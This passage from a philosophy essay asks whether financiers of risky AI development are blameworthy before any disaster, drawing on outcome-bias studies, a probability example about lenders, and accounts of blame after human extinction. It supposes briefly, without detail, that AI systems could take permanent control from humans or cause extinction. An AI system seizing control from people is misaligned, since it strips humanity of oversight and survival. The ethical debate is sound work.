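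People seem to infer from a bad result that the agent was careless. Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene instead attribute our conflicting intuitions about results to two separate mental processes. In later work with Izabela Skoczeń, Kneer connects the effect of outcomes with hindsight bias, our tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened.

It isn't always a mistake to infer carelessness from harm. Suppose half of all lenders finance projects with a one in a thousand risk of disaster, and the other half finance projects with a one in a hundred risk. We know nothing else about a particular lender except that her project ended in disaster. The probability that she chose the riskier kind is then:

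0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91

A safe outcome would barely change the probability, but a disaster can be strong evidence that a lender was careless.

But this reasoning is appropriate only when we don't know what the lender knew. Gil and Fay read the same assessment, and we know what was in it. Even if the disaster suggests that the assessment may have been too optimistic, it can't show that Gil ignored more than Fay did. In real cases, contracts, risk assessments and share prospectuses record much of what financiers knew, so we should consult those before drawing conclusions from the outcome.

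The studies support Enoch and Marmor, because people's preference for blaming by results largely disappeared when they could see both outcomes. But the studies do not prove that blameworthiness is independent of results. People can be wrong whether they compare two cases or look at only one, and their answers about short scenarios may not predict how they would judge ten million deaths.

If the studies are right, though, people today may find AI's financiers less negligent than they would if they also imagined the same loans ending in disaster, because everyone is in the position of a participant who has read only the harmless scenario.

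### If nobody is left to blame anyone

After the disaster that Gil helped to finance, billions of people could still condemn him, sue him and send him to prison. If humans permanently lost control to AI systems, survivors could condemn those responsible but might no longer have courts able to punish them. Extinction would kill Gil and everyone who could condemn, sue or imprison him.

If Gil wrongly helped to cause the extinction of humanity, he would be to blame for it, even with nobody left to say so. Enoch and Marmor point out that a person can be blameworthy when nobody has any reason to believe that he is. A man who commits a perfect murder, for example, deserves blame although no one will ever accuse him.

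Gil would still be blameworthy if he killed everyone who could blame him, on either of two accounts of blameworthiness. Some philosophers, influenced by P. F. Strawson, think that being blameworthy consists in being someone whom it is appropriate to resent or condemn. Extinction would leave nobody to resent Gil, but these philosophers can say that it would be appropriate for anyone who was there to resent him. Enoch and Marmor think instead that it is appropriate to condemn people because they are blameworthy, so Gil's blameworthiness doesn't depend on anyone being there to condemn him.

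Blaming people is different because it is an act, and we do it partly for its effects. It can deter others, lead wrongdoers to make amends or persuade them to change. After extinction it can do none of these. If we hold back most of our blame until a gamble goes badly, we can never fully blame anyone for gambling with extinction. Lewis's lottery fails for the same reason. Nobody would be left to impose even the heaviest penalty, so a lender who could be punished only for helping to cause extinction would have nothing to fear from the law.

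Nagel's point about conditional verdicts shows that blame for results can have some use before the results are known. A critic can tell a lender today that if this project kills everyone, she will have helped to do something far worse than reckless lending. The warning has to come before the outcome, but it may make her reconsider even if Hartman is right that the outcome would make her more blameworthy.

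One reason to be careful about blaming people before a disaster is that critics may overestimate the danger or misunderstand what a financier knew. Another comes from Henning Jensen, who argues that if we blamed everyone for merely taking risks, we would demand so much care that people could hardly function as moral agents. He thinks this is a good reason to be harder on negligent drivers who hurt someone than on equally culpable ones who don't.

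That is sensible advice about driving, because most people survive accidents and can hold the drivers responsible afterwards. Extinction would leave no one to do this, so a society can't wait for it before assigning blame. We can still respect Jensen's concern by blaming people only for serious risks that they knew, or should have known, to be unjustified. If blame can help prevent extinction, it must do so by influencing lenders like Fay and Hana, whose loans have not yet hurt anyone and who can still refuse to make the next one.
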